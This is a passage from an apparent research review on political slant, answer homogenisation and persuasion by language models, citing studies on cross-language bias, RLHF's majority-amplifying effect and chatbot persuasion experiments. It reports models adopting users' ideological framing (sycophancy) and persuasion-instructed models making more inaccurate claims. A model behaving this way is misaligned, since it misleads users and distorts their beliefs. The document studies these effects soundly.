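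The answers varied with the language and the model maker's region. The dimension that accounted for the most variation (54.7%) ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, and answers in Western languages fell towards the progressive end. American models writing in English gave more favourable answers than Chinese models writing in Chinese about Hong Kong's opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and less favourable answers about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

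Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini described people associated with equality and sustainability more favourably, while xAI's Grok did the same for people associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to Grok than to Gemini, which is surprising given the public debate about these companies.

Buyl and colleagues' title claims more than they could show. They didn't try to identify what caused the differences between models, because most companies publish too little about how they build them. A Chinese model could resemble official Chinese opinion because of the text available for training, the raters or a deliberate policy. Each model also graded its own descriptions, so some of the difference between two models may come from how they grade rather than how they write.

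Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested how much the language of a question can change a comparison between models. They used the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places respondents on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large) answered it four times each in English, Spanish and French. Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed which model was further left, or more libertarian, in four or five of the ten possible pairs, depending on the language and the scale.

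Two unrelated rankings of five models would disagree on five of the ten pairs, on average, so the English ranking was almost no guide to the rankings in the other languages. Five models are a small sample, and some of the reversals were between models with nearly equal scores, whose order a small change can reverse. But the broad pattern persisted when Levy Yeyati and colleagues used new translations, so it isn't just the result of a fault in the official ones. The size of particular shifts, and in some cases their direction, changed with the wording and the questionnaire.

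Other multilingual studies disagree about how much language matters. Levy Yeyati and colleagues report that Helwe and colleagues (2025) tested fifteen models in 33 languages and found that changing the language moved a model's position about two and a half times as far as assigning it a nationality. Weeber and colleagues found very few significant differences across five European languages. They kept only the six of fifteen models that answered consistently, which may help explain why they found so little variation. Their languages also belong to neighbouring countries that share a good deal of political vocabulary.

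Where a chatbot's answers do differ between languages, users will find it hard to object, because most people use a chatbot in only one or two languages. A Spanish speaker has no easy way of knowing that the same product gives English speakers a different answer.

### The dispute over questionnaires

Many of these measurements require a model to choose from fixed answers. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues argued that the results of such tests depend as much on the prompt as on the model. They found twelve earlier studies that had given models the Political Compass, which offers four degrees of agreement and no neutral option. Ten of the twelve had used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four.

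Röttger and colleagues first gave ten models the statements and the four options without insisting on a choice. Four of the models never chose an option, and even the most compliant model failed to choose about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 responses that made no choice, 63 argued for both sides. The researchers then added pressure in stages, ending with a claim that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. Some models complied more as the threats grew, while the Llama 2 models stopped complying. If a model takes a side only under such pressure, its choice is weak evidence of what it would tell an ordinary user.

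Small changes in wording also affected the results. GPT-3.5 came out much further left and more libertarian when the prompt told it to "state" its opinion than when it asked how the model "perceives" the statements. The difference was larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. Across ten such paraphrases, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral 7B to 14. Both models stayed in the libertarian left quarter of the chart throughout, so the test was a reliable measure of which way they leaned but not of how far.

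When Röttger and colleagues asked for free text instead, such as a blog post that took a clear stance, GPT-3.5 switched sides on 19 statements and Mistral on 23, always from agreement to disagreement. A model that tends to tick "agree" whatever the statement would produce this pattern, and anyone scoring its questionnaire would mistake the habit for ideology. On the economic statements, about two-thirds of the changes were towards the right, so at least some of the leftward lean in earlier studies may come from the questionnaire.

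Researchers who had used the method also came to share part of this objection. David Rozado's early tests of ChatGPT told it to choose one of the options. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), he wrote that forcing such a choice does not accurately reflect how people typically use these systems, though he still thought political bias was likely to appear in subtler ways in ordinary use. In *LLM Tropes*, Wright, Arora and colleagues also noted that stances vary greatly with the prompt, and they analysed 156,000 responses to the 62 statements so that their results would not depend on any single wording. Ceron and colleagues collected 2,160 answers to each policy statement from every model, using 72 versions of the prompt. Averaging over many versions gives a fairer estimate of a model's tendency, and a score near zero can show that the model has no consistent tendency on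 that issue.

The objection is a stronger reason to doubt precise Political Compass scores than to doubt that models differ, because Buyl and colleagues found large differences without asking models for an opinion. Letting models answer in free text doesn't make their answers stable, however. When Röttger and colleagues reworded the requests in their open-ended test, GPT-3.5 switched sides on 13 statements and Mistral on 10.

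### Taking up the user's framing

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found that politically loaded wording shifts a model's answers in a predictable direction, so the changes are not random noise that a researcher could average away. The paper calls this ideological mimicry, meaning that the model's stance moves towards the position implied by the user's words. It is a form of sycophancy that doesn't require the user to state an opinion.

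Researchers tested seven open-weight and three closed models on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. In one condition they changed only the question's vocabulary, writing "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other. In another they began from an assumption, such as that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy. In a third they left the question unchanged and added a short biography of the user. The models answered both by multiple choice and in free text.

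On a five-point scale, changing the vocabulary moved the average answer by 0.74 points, and changing the assumption moved it by 1.14. Vocabulary alone reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of paired questions for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the closed ones. The assumptions had a particularly strong effect in free text, so the effect was not an artefact of the multiple-choice format. When the biography called the user liberal or conservative, every model with enough data shifted its answers towards that ideology. Stated ideology had a much larger effect than race, gender, age or education.

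Some of this may be reasonable. "Illegal" and "undocumented" don't mean quite the same thing, as Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge, and a model that receives a relevant claim about public services might be right to take it into account. It is harder to justify changing an answer about policy because the person asking is conservative. The experiment did not isolate the cause, but training on human ratings (RLHF) is a plausible one. Earlier work that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues cite found that RLHF can make models more likely to agree with their users.

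### One worldview, several or none

The evidence suggests that models favour several worldviews rather than sharing a dominant one, though they may not hold them as firmly as a person might. Many studies find a lean towards socially liberal and economically left-wing answers, which matches the balance of political text in the English datasets that Ceron and colleagues examined. But most of those studies tested Western models in English, often with questionnaires that may exaggerate the lean. Models from China, Russia and the Arab countries describe the same people noticeably differently, and so do models from two American companies when they use the same language.

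Röttger and colleagues also found that a model's opinion stayed the same on some statements however they asked, but changed with the phrasing on others. They thought later models might become more consistent as developers trained them more thoroughly. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' closed models had a lower rate of reversals, which would fit that expectation, although three models are too few to establish it.

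OpenAI's warning applies best to questions that a model answers the same way however they are worded, because it could then favour one view across a whole population. When the model instead adopts each user's framing, two people who disagree could both become more confident in their own views.

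## How many people come to get the same answer

A model with a slant can still give different people different answers. If it preferred view A to view B by 60 to 40 and answered in that proportion, 40 of every 100 people who asked would hear B. Training on human preferences can remove most of this variety, even when the raters are at least as divided as the text the model learned from.

### From a majority to near-unanimity

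During RLHF the developer pushes the model towards answers that score highly with the reward model, and subtracts a penalty as the model's probabilities move away from those it started with. Without the penalty, the best strategy is to give the top-scoring answer every time, however small its lead. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents this result as a theorem and notes that such a model ignores minority preferences. With the penalty, the best probabilities follow a standard formula:

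trained probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the probabilities are the right-hand side's values for all possible answers, scaled to add up to 1. β (beta) is the strength of the penalty. Because exp is the exponential function, each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's probability by a fixed factor, and a small β makes that factor large.

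Suppose the original model gives view A in 60% of its answers and view B in 40%, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and that 60% of raters prefer A to B. Reward models commonly rely on the Bradley–Terry assumption that the gap between two answers' rewards equals the natural log of the odds that a rater prefers the first to the second. The gap here is therefore ln 1.5. Training multiplies the original odds by exp(gap/β), which is 1.5 to the power 10 when β is 0.1. The new odds are 1.5 to the power 11, or about 86 to 1, so A appears in about 98.9% of answers.

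A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started:

| β | Odds of A to B after training | Share of answers that give A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 5,000 to 1 | 99.98% |
| 0.1 | about 86 to 1 | 98.9% |
| 0.5 | 3.4 to 1 | 77.1% |
| 1 | 2.25 to 1 | 69.2% |
| 10 | 1.56 to 1 | 61.0% |

The majority grows because training maximises the reward instead of reproducing the split in raters' preferences, as a poll would. Even if raters had favoured A by only 51 to 49, training with a β of 0.1 would have raised A from 60% to 69% of answers.

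The example assumes that there are only two answers, differing only in the view they express, that the reward model matches the raters' preferences exactly, and that training reaches the best possible result. None of this is quite true in practice, and the β of 0.1 is only illustrative. Raters may also prefer an answer that explains both views to one that takes a side. By the same arithmetic, nearly everyone would then get the balanced answer, and that uniformity would be much less worrying.

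The reward gap can also come from a reward model's mistake rather than a real majority. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' scores with human ratings for several hundred answers, with 25 ratings for each. The scores matched the ratings less well among answers that people liked about equally. Part of that drop is statistical, because correlations tend to shrink when the items differ little. But if a reward model mistakenly scored two equally popular answers 0.405 apart, training would amplify the mistake just as it would a real preference.

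A strong penalty also has a disadvantage, which is that views the original model neglected stay neglected. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) analyses a version of the formula equivalent to β = 1. If the original model gives a view in 1% of its answers, and 60% of raters prefer that view, it still appears in only 1.5% of answers after training. A view that the original model never gives stays at zero whatever the raters think. The paper calls the extreme case "preference collapse" and shows that other penalties of the same general family don't prevent it. Adjusting β changes how much the raters' preferences count relative to the pretraining text, but a view that is rare in the text and unpopular with the raters stays rare at any setting.

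### How alike the answers are

The formula describes an ideal case, so researchers have to measure whether real models behave this way. In an early attempt, *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) compared models' answers with human writing of the kind the models had probably learned from. The researchers took ten Goodreads reviews of each of 742 books and asked five models to review the same books. Readers' average opinion of a book ranged from very negative to very positive. Llama-2-chat, a model trained to hold conversations, averaged above 0.85 for most books on a scale of positivity from zero to one. Someone who relied on it would have seen praise for nearly every book, including those that many readers disliked.

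Jiang and colleagues tested a wider range of requests, using 100 open-ended questions that people had put to a chatbot. They collected 50 answers to each question from every model and reported 25 models in detail. To compare answers, they used software to convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. A similarity of 1 means two lists point in the same direction. When one model answered one question repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from Alibaba produced an identical motto for a page about success and wealth, and models from rival companies used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

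For comparison with these figures, answers to unrelated questions have a similarity of only about 0.1, but Jiang and colleagues gave that number as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline. For a stricter comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured the similarity between pairs of the original answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and another of time as a thief. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same question in the same sort of prose. This doesn't explain all of it, because the original pairs exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often.

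Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the study's best-known example, in which models wrote a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In 750 new answers from 15 more recent models, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver, while many other comparisons appeared occasionally. Among 2,150 of the original study's answers, 90.2% used a river. These figures correct the original description, but one dominant answer with a few rare alternatives is closer to the worked example than two groups would be. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so answers on other topics would look less uniform.

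Neither study could show that people would have given more varied answers. The comparison of time to a river is at least as old as the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, and human writers might use it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

A metaphor is also quite different from a belief about the world. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, studied something closer to belief by counting factual claims. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, split the answers into 70 million claims, and grouped claims that implied one another. They then calculated how many equally common claims would produce the same spread. If a model made one claim constantly and a hundred others once each, this number would be close to one.

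By this measure, most families of models have become more varied since late 2022, contrary to the usual account. GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621. The first 40 results of a Google search scored 3,110, which Wright and colleagues consider an underestimate because they sampled the search results less completely. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more and so repeat the same material.

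The improvement over time seems to conflict with Schaeffer and colleagues' results, in which newer models repeated themselves about as much as those Jiang and colleagues had tested. But the studies measured different things. Wright and colleagues pooled answers to 200 requests, whereas the other studies mostly repeated one request. A newer model may know and mention more facts about nuclear power, which would raise a count of claims, even if it reaches the same conclusion each time somebody asks whether to build a reactor.

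Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, looked at conclusions more directly and compared models before and after post-training. They asked models from eight families for the best or most promising way to deal with climate change, using 64 wordings and collecting 50 answers to each, and sorted the solutions into 48 topics. The odds that an answer mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times as high in the larger post-trained models as in the smaller base models. (For example, a 45-fold increase in odds would take a topic from 10% of answers to 83%.) Political and social approaches and alternative economic systems became rarer. A similar test on poverty and homelessness also found less variety, with universal basic income mentioned more often and reform of landlords' practices less often.

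This pattern fits the worked example, in which post-training makes some answers nearly universal and others nearly absent. Like Bladon and Bent's comparison of base and chat models, it doesn't prove that raters' preferences were the cause. The request for a single best solution, usually in one sentence, also left little room for alternatives. A person who asked for a list of options might have seen several of the missing topics.

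### Writing with a model

People who write with a model may pass on the answers it gives most often to readers who never used it. Padmakumar and He (2024) compared argumentative essays that people wrote with and without a model's help. The assisted essays were less varied, and Wu and colleagues report that this was partly because the model's output varied little. Schaeffer and colleagues associate this result with a model that had been through instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests.

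Other experiments have reached similar conclusions. Doshi and Hauser summarised theirs in the title of a 2024 paper, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. If that holds generally, it will be hard to correct, because each writer has a good reason to accept the help and can't see the loss of diversity in their own text. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) also found that writing shifted towards Western styles.

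Similar essays are weaker evidence of similar beliefs, since a writer may keep a suggestion without believing it. The essays still matter to the wider argument because the next reader sees only the finished text.

### Settling what a word means

People can receive the same answer to a question without noticing that the model has also decided what the question means. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) name this problem in the title of their paper, *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. It occurs when a term has several legitimate meanings and a model settles on one, bypassing the discussion through which people would ordinarily choose. The definition excludes words with one clearly correct meaning in context.

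In 2023 a school district in Iowa used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue for books that depicted "sex acts", which it had to remove. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the Bible is a borderline case. A yes or no from the model hides the reasons for classifying the book the other way. In an insurance dispute that depended on the answer, the American judge Kevin Newsom asked a model whether installing a trampoline in the ground counts as "landscaping". The model's answer was that it could, but other wordings of the question produced the opposite answer. A judge who decides either way has to give reasons, which lawyers can criticise, and a higher court can overturn the decision.

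People and institutions often settle what ambiguous words mean, too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that language models are different because so many people can consult the same one cheaply, because users tend to treat its answer as final, and because there is usually no procedure for appeal. The last reason seems the strongest. A dictionary also reaches many people and sounds authoritative, but its editors are identifiable and readers can see the competing definitions on the page.

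The paper uses "interpretive lock-in" to mean that an early reading becomes the default because others build on it. If a model's translation of a novel gives a deliberately ambiguous phrase a single clear meaning, and later editions copy the translation, readers lose the ambiguity. If researchers use a model to label posts as "toxic", its reading of that word becomes part of the dataset, and later studies treat the labels as fact. Courts face a similar danger because one ruling constrains the next, but they have developed ways to limit it. Some judges decide only the dispute in front of them, and courts can decline to rule on a question they think the public is still debating. A chatbot has no comparable practice of leaving a question open for others.

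By the definitions used here, these are cases of entrenchment. Someone can still retranslate the novel or relabel the posts, but this gets harder as more work depends on the first reading. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the danger grows when many models interpret a term the same way, because nobody then encounters the rival reading that might prompt a correction.

The examples that Gur-Arieh and colleagues give don't show that models generally agree. They cite research in which different models applied different definitions of hate speech, and another study in which models disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what would benefit humanity. They count disagreement as a problem too, because people may use the same word without realising that they mean different things by it. One fair objection is that the theory is hard to test if both agreement and disagreement count as harmful. They would reply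 that the harm lies in settling a contested meaning where nobody can see or challenge the choice. That is a reasonable moral position, but only the cases of agreement support the claim that many people get the same answer. The paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often any of this happens.

### Whether users can get the variety back

If the model still contains the rare answers, a different prompt or a different way of choosing words might bring them out. The simplest method is to raise the temperature, which makes the choice of words more random. If temperature acted on whole answers, doubling it in the worked example would reduce the odds from 86 to 1 to their square root, about 9 to 1, and the model would still answer A 90% of the time. In practice temperature acts on one word at a time, and high settings tend to produce incoherent text. Wu and colleagues tried several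 settings and also asked models to write as particular people, but neither method restored the variety of the human reviews.

Jiang and colleagues tested min-p, which adjusts how many unlikely words the model may consider according to how confident it is. With min-p, 61.2% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that changes to training should be part of the solution, so that users would not have to choose special settings. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that min-p's own human evaluations do not show that it increases variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

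Schaeffer and colleagues had more success changing the wording of the request. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, or asking it to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, made the answers more varied by several measures. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise reliably, and many more answers could not be classified. They did not test whether the new metaphors were good. Their results suggest that prompting can make a dominant answer less common more easily than it can produce new ones.

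It may be harder to get varied answers to political and practical questions this way. Peter and colleagues told four widely used models to brainstorm very different climate solutions before answering. This made renewable energy less dominant, but alternative economic systems remained almost absent. ClimateGPT, a model specialised for climate questions, kept more of the original variety, though it also neglected some topics. Using several specialised models is one way to pursue pluralistic alignment, which means building models to represent several reasonable views.

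There is better evidence for retrieval, in which a system looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Wright and colleagues found that it raised the average variety of claims by about 70% compared with answers from memory. The gain depended on the documents. Topics connected with the United States benefited more than those from many other countries, probably because the researchers had searched from a US location. Even with retrieval, the models' claims were less varied than those in the search results themselves. Retrieval would lose much of its value if models came to write most of the documents.

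All these methods work better when a company applies them for everyone. A user who has to ask for alternatives must first suspect that they exist. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* also observes that conversations with chatbots mostly take place in private, so people have little chance to discover that others received the same answer. A company could rewrite requests or search for more varied sources without being asked, but it would then have to decide which questions deserve varied answers.

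### When the same answer is the right one

Many questions have one right answer, so variety in the answers means that some are wrong. Nobody is worse off because every model gives the same boiling point for water. Programming is a less obvious case. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved coding problems with a narrower range of methods than people did, but its solutions were more often correct and efficient. Peter and colleagues accept that post-training should remove some of what a base model produces, such as toxic or inaccurate text. Renewable energy may also deserve to be the most common answer to their question about the climate.

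This is a strong objection to treating every loss of variety as harm, but a weaker defence of uniform answers in general, because preference training increases a majority's share whether the majority is right or wrong. An answer's reward rises whether raters prefer it for its accuracy or for its familiarity, so users cannot tell from the uniformity of the answers which kind of preference produced it.

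Asking a second model is a limited check. Five doctors who examine a patient separately and agree provide much better evidence than one, but models that learned from similar text may all repeat the same mistake. Jiang and colleagues suggest that different companies' models may be alike partly because they share sources of data or were trained on text that other models wrote. Even a correct answer can carry a risk when everyone uses it. Wu and colleagues warn that if programmers at many companies accept similar code, a security flaw in it could appear in all their products at once.

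## How conversations with models change what people believe

A uniform answer matters to a society only if people come to believe it. The effect on public opinion depends on how many people a model reaches, how much it changes each person's view, and how long the change lasts. Suppose 20% of a country's adults discuss a policy with a chatbot whose answers favour it, and each conversation raises their agreement by 5 points on a 100-point scale. Average agreement in the country rises by 1 point. If only a seventh of this remains ten months later, the lasting change is about 0.14 points. The calculation assumes that every conversation pushes in the same direction. If half of them raised agreement and half lowered it equally, the average would not change, though people's views might end up further apart.

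### How many people, and for what

OpenAI said in 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, or roughly one person in nine worldwide, and that search use had nearly tripled in a year. In July, The Information reported that the number of weekly users was close to one billion, which the company had aimed to reach seven months earlier. The system card's warning depends on people using models to find things out. Weekly user counts don't measure this kind of use, but the growth in search suggests that it is common.

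*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seeking information, writing and processing documents made up 89.5% of users' messages to chatbots on political subjects, which included taxes, courts, war and state services as well as parties and ideology. Few people seem to want a political argument with a chatbot, but most of the large experiments on persuasion test a chatbot that argues for one side.

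In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) stress that a person has to receive a message before accepting it. Getting a message to voters is expensive for a political campaign. In *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, Hedrih (2026) reports an estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 by chatbot and $100 by traditional methods, but traditional methods currently reach large numbers of people more effectively. A general-purpose assistant doesn't have this problem, because its users come to it with their own questions. The difficulty of reaching people, which is the main obstacle for propagandists, therefore does little to limit the everyday influence that OpenAI warned about.

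### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment that was fairly close to everyday use. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, they asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest used a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant favour one side, and independent judges found that 86% of its full-sentence suggestions supported that side.

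Participants wrote most of their sentences (63%) without accepting a suggestion. Even so, people with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. In a survey about their own views after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The two assistants shifted average opinion by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small.

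Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those whose views the assistant supported and 30% of those whose views it contradicted thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

Jakesch and colleagues doubted that good arguments could fully explain the effect, because arguments should win people over gradually, but the posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. They raised the possibility that people without firm opinions infer what they think from what they write. If so, a writer who accepts a suggested phrase for convenience may later come to believe it.

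The experiment has clear limits. The researchers surveyed participants in the same session, so the results can't show whether the change lasted a day. They also made the assistant strongly one-sided and chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views. A later study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, partly addresses the last limit. In two experiments with 2,582 people, attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, on which many people presumably have firm opinions.

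### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied how persuasive chatbots can be when told to persuade. Their paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

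Models were most persuasive when they used facts, or at least claims that sounded like facts. Models told only to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points, and those told to provide facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Appealing to the listener's moral values was less effective than the plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to each person, which many commentators had feared, added only about 0.4 points.

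How a developer trained a model after pretraining affected its persuasiveness more than the model's size did. A tenfold increase in the scale of pretraining added about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. A company that adjusts post-training to make its model more helpful could therefore also make it more persuasive without intending to.

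Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive conditions also tended to be the least accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive. These results fit the idea that the errors are a by-product of making many claims quickly.

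Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), from the same group, then compared models with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which covers four experiments and 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn bonuses. Relative to a neutral conversation, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points and the models by about 14 points.

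The models' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. Their messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them, and their checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

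People also acted differently after the conversations. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with a model gave 21 pence more on average than a control group, and those who had talked with professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more.

The evidence on whether conversation makes models more persuasive is mixed. In the 2025 experiments, talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message that a model had written. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which neither conversation nor tailored messages persuaded people more than a single basic argument did. Both sets of results suggest that tailoring adds little.

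### How quickly the effect fades

| Study | People | Treatment | Immediate effect | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues, 2023 | 1,506 | Writing with a slanted assistant | About 0.2 standard deviations | No follow-up |
| Experiment in *Nature*, 2025 | More than 2,000 | About six minutes with a chatbot favouring Harris or Trump | 3.9 points towards Harris among likely Trump voters | About a third, after some weeks |
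| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | Chatbot told to persuade | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% after a month (GPT-4o) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 4,055 in the three experiments on opinion | Chatbot told to persuade | 12.9 points among those who returned | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |

The *Nature* experiment took place in the United States. The figures for its immediate effect come from a summary by Bailey and Torres (2025), *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, and those for the later effect come from PsyPost's summary, *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated*.

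Most of the change disappears within a few weeks or months. In the 2025 study, roughly 60% of it was gone after one month. At that rate, only 1% would be left after five months, but the 2026 study found about 14% left after a median of ten months. Most of the change may therefore fade quickly and the small remainder slowly, though the studies used different models and issues. The remainder is also uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points and the follow-up was not preregistered. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was the effect on donations.

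These experiments mostly measured single conversations, whereas OpenAI's warning concerns people who consult the same systems for years. Repeated conversations could have a larger effect than one. Suppose each conversation moves a person by 3 points and 40% of the accumulated change survives until the next one, a month later. Over many conversations, the total change just after each one approaches 5 points, because 3 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 5, and falls to about 2 points before the next. If the change faded more slowly, it would build up to a higher level. In either case, the person drifts back after the conversations stop, so the influence depends on continued use and is not yet entrenchment. Hackenburg and colleagues call for experiments on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

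### Influence that nobody intended

Experiments in which a chatbot is told to change someone's mind show what is possible, but OpenAI warned mainly about unplanned influence. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested something closer to this by asking 4,088 Americans to discuss policy proposals with one of six models, none of which had instructions to persuade. A control group talked with the same models about travel.

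About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average person's answers moved by 0.94 points on American political issues and 1.30 points on rules for chatbots. These averages overstate the models' effect because they count movement in both directions, and people often answer the same question a little differently the second time. The shifts were still larger than in the control group, though modest compared with those from models told to persuade.

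Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable difference in how the six models, each from a different company, influenced people. If this is right, switching to another company's chatbot would do little to protect anyone from a slant the models share. But each model discussed each topic with only about 43 people on average, too few to rule out moderate differences.

A model can also influence people without giving reasons. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their own answer in about 33% of the trials where the system disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. People may hold on to political and moral convictions more firmly than to a quick impression of faces.

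A model's tone, as well as its opinions, can influence users in unintended ways. *Playing with the dials of belief* describes a hypothetical developer that makes its assistant more soothing in political conversations. If training had often treated anger about policing as unsafe but accepted anger about taxes, the new tone would soften complaints about policing more than complaints about taxes. A test of the model's stated opinions would probably miss this slant.

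This sort of influence may be harder to guard against than deliberate persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people a chatbot was meant to persuade them cut its effect from about 13 points to 6.3. An otherwise identical notice that left out the purpose made no difference. A company that doesn't intend its assistant to persuade anyone has no such purpose to disclose. It could warn users that the model may lean one way on a topic, but only if it knew about the lean.

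### A model that agrees with everyone

Sycophancy would push people in different directions, each towards what they already think. *AI Pandering* (2026) points out that a chatbot's responses adapt to what the user has already said. This gives a chatbot more opportunity to flatter than a search engine has.

A model that agrees with each user affects public opinion quite differently from one with a fixed slant. Two people's agreement with a policy might be 30 and 70 out of 100. A model that favours a position of 60, and moves each of them a tenth of the way towards it, leaves them at 33 and 69, which brings them closer together and raises their average from 50 to 51. If the model instead agrees with both and moves each a tenth further from the midpoint of 50, they end up further apart, at 28 and 72, with the same average as before.

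Researchers can therefore look for sycophancy by measuring how widely opinions vary after people talk with a model. Hewitt and colleagues found that the standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1 points on the ten-point scale, which fits the second pattern better than the first. The evidence is weak because the increase was not clearly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggested sycophancy as a possible explanation but did not test it.

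A small experiment supports the idea that people tend to keep their opinions when a chatbot agrees with them. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of participants changed their opinion after talking with a chatbot that always opposed them, compared with 33% for one that reinforced their view and 31% for a balanced one. The experiment had 83 participants, so the difference between the opposing and reinforcing chatbots could be due to chance.

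Programming models to disagree may not always help. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, found signs that people with extreme views became more entrenched when a chatbot disagreed with them, though this finding is exploratory and based on a reading of the conversations. People did not usually become more entrenched in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, where 48% of those who had opposed a position supported it after talking with a model.

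*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) argues that sycophancy can entrench beliefs. That is plausible, but testing it would require giving contrary evidence to people who had spent months talking with an agreeable model and to people who had used a less agreeable one, then comparing their responses. The experiments above measured people's final opinions, not how they responded to later evidence.

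If sycophancy entrenches beliefs, it entrenches many different ones, which is a problem for any version of the argument in which one ideology takes over. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) reply in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that fitting a model to each user merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, and that lock-in can occur in those too. OpenAI's wording allows for this, because the system card uses the plurals "ideologies" and "worldviews".

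The harm would be different, however, in a country of many small echo chambers. People would reconsider their own convictions less often but would still have plenty of opponents, so reflection would suffer more than contestation. Such a society would also find it hard to pass a single set of beliefs to the next generation, unless one group had some other advantage, such as control of the schools.

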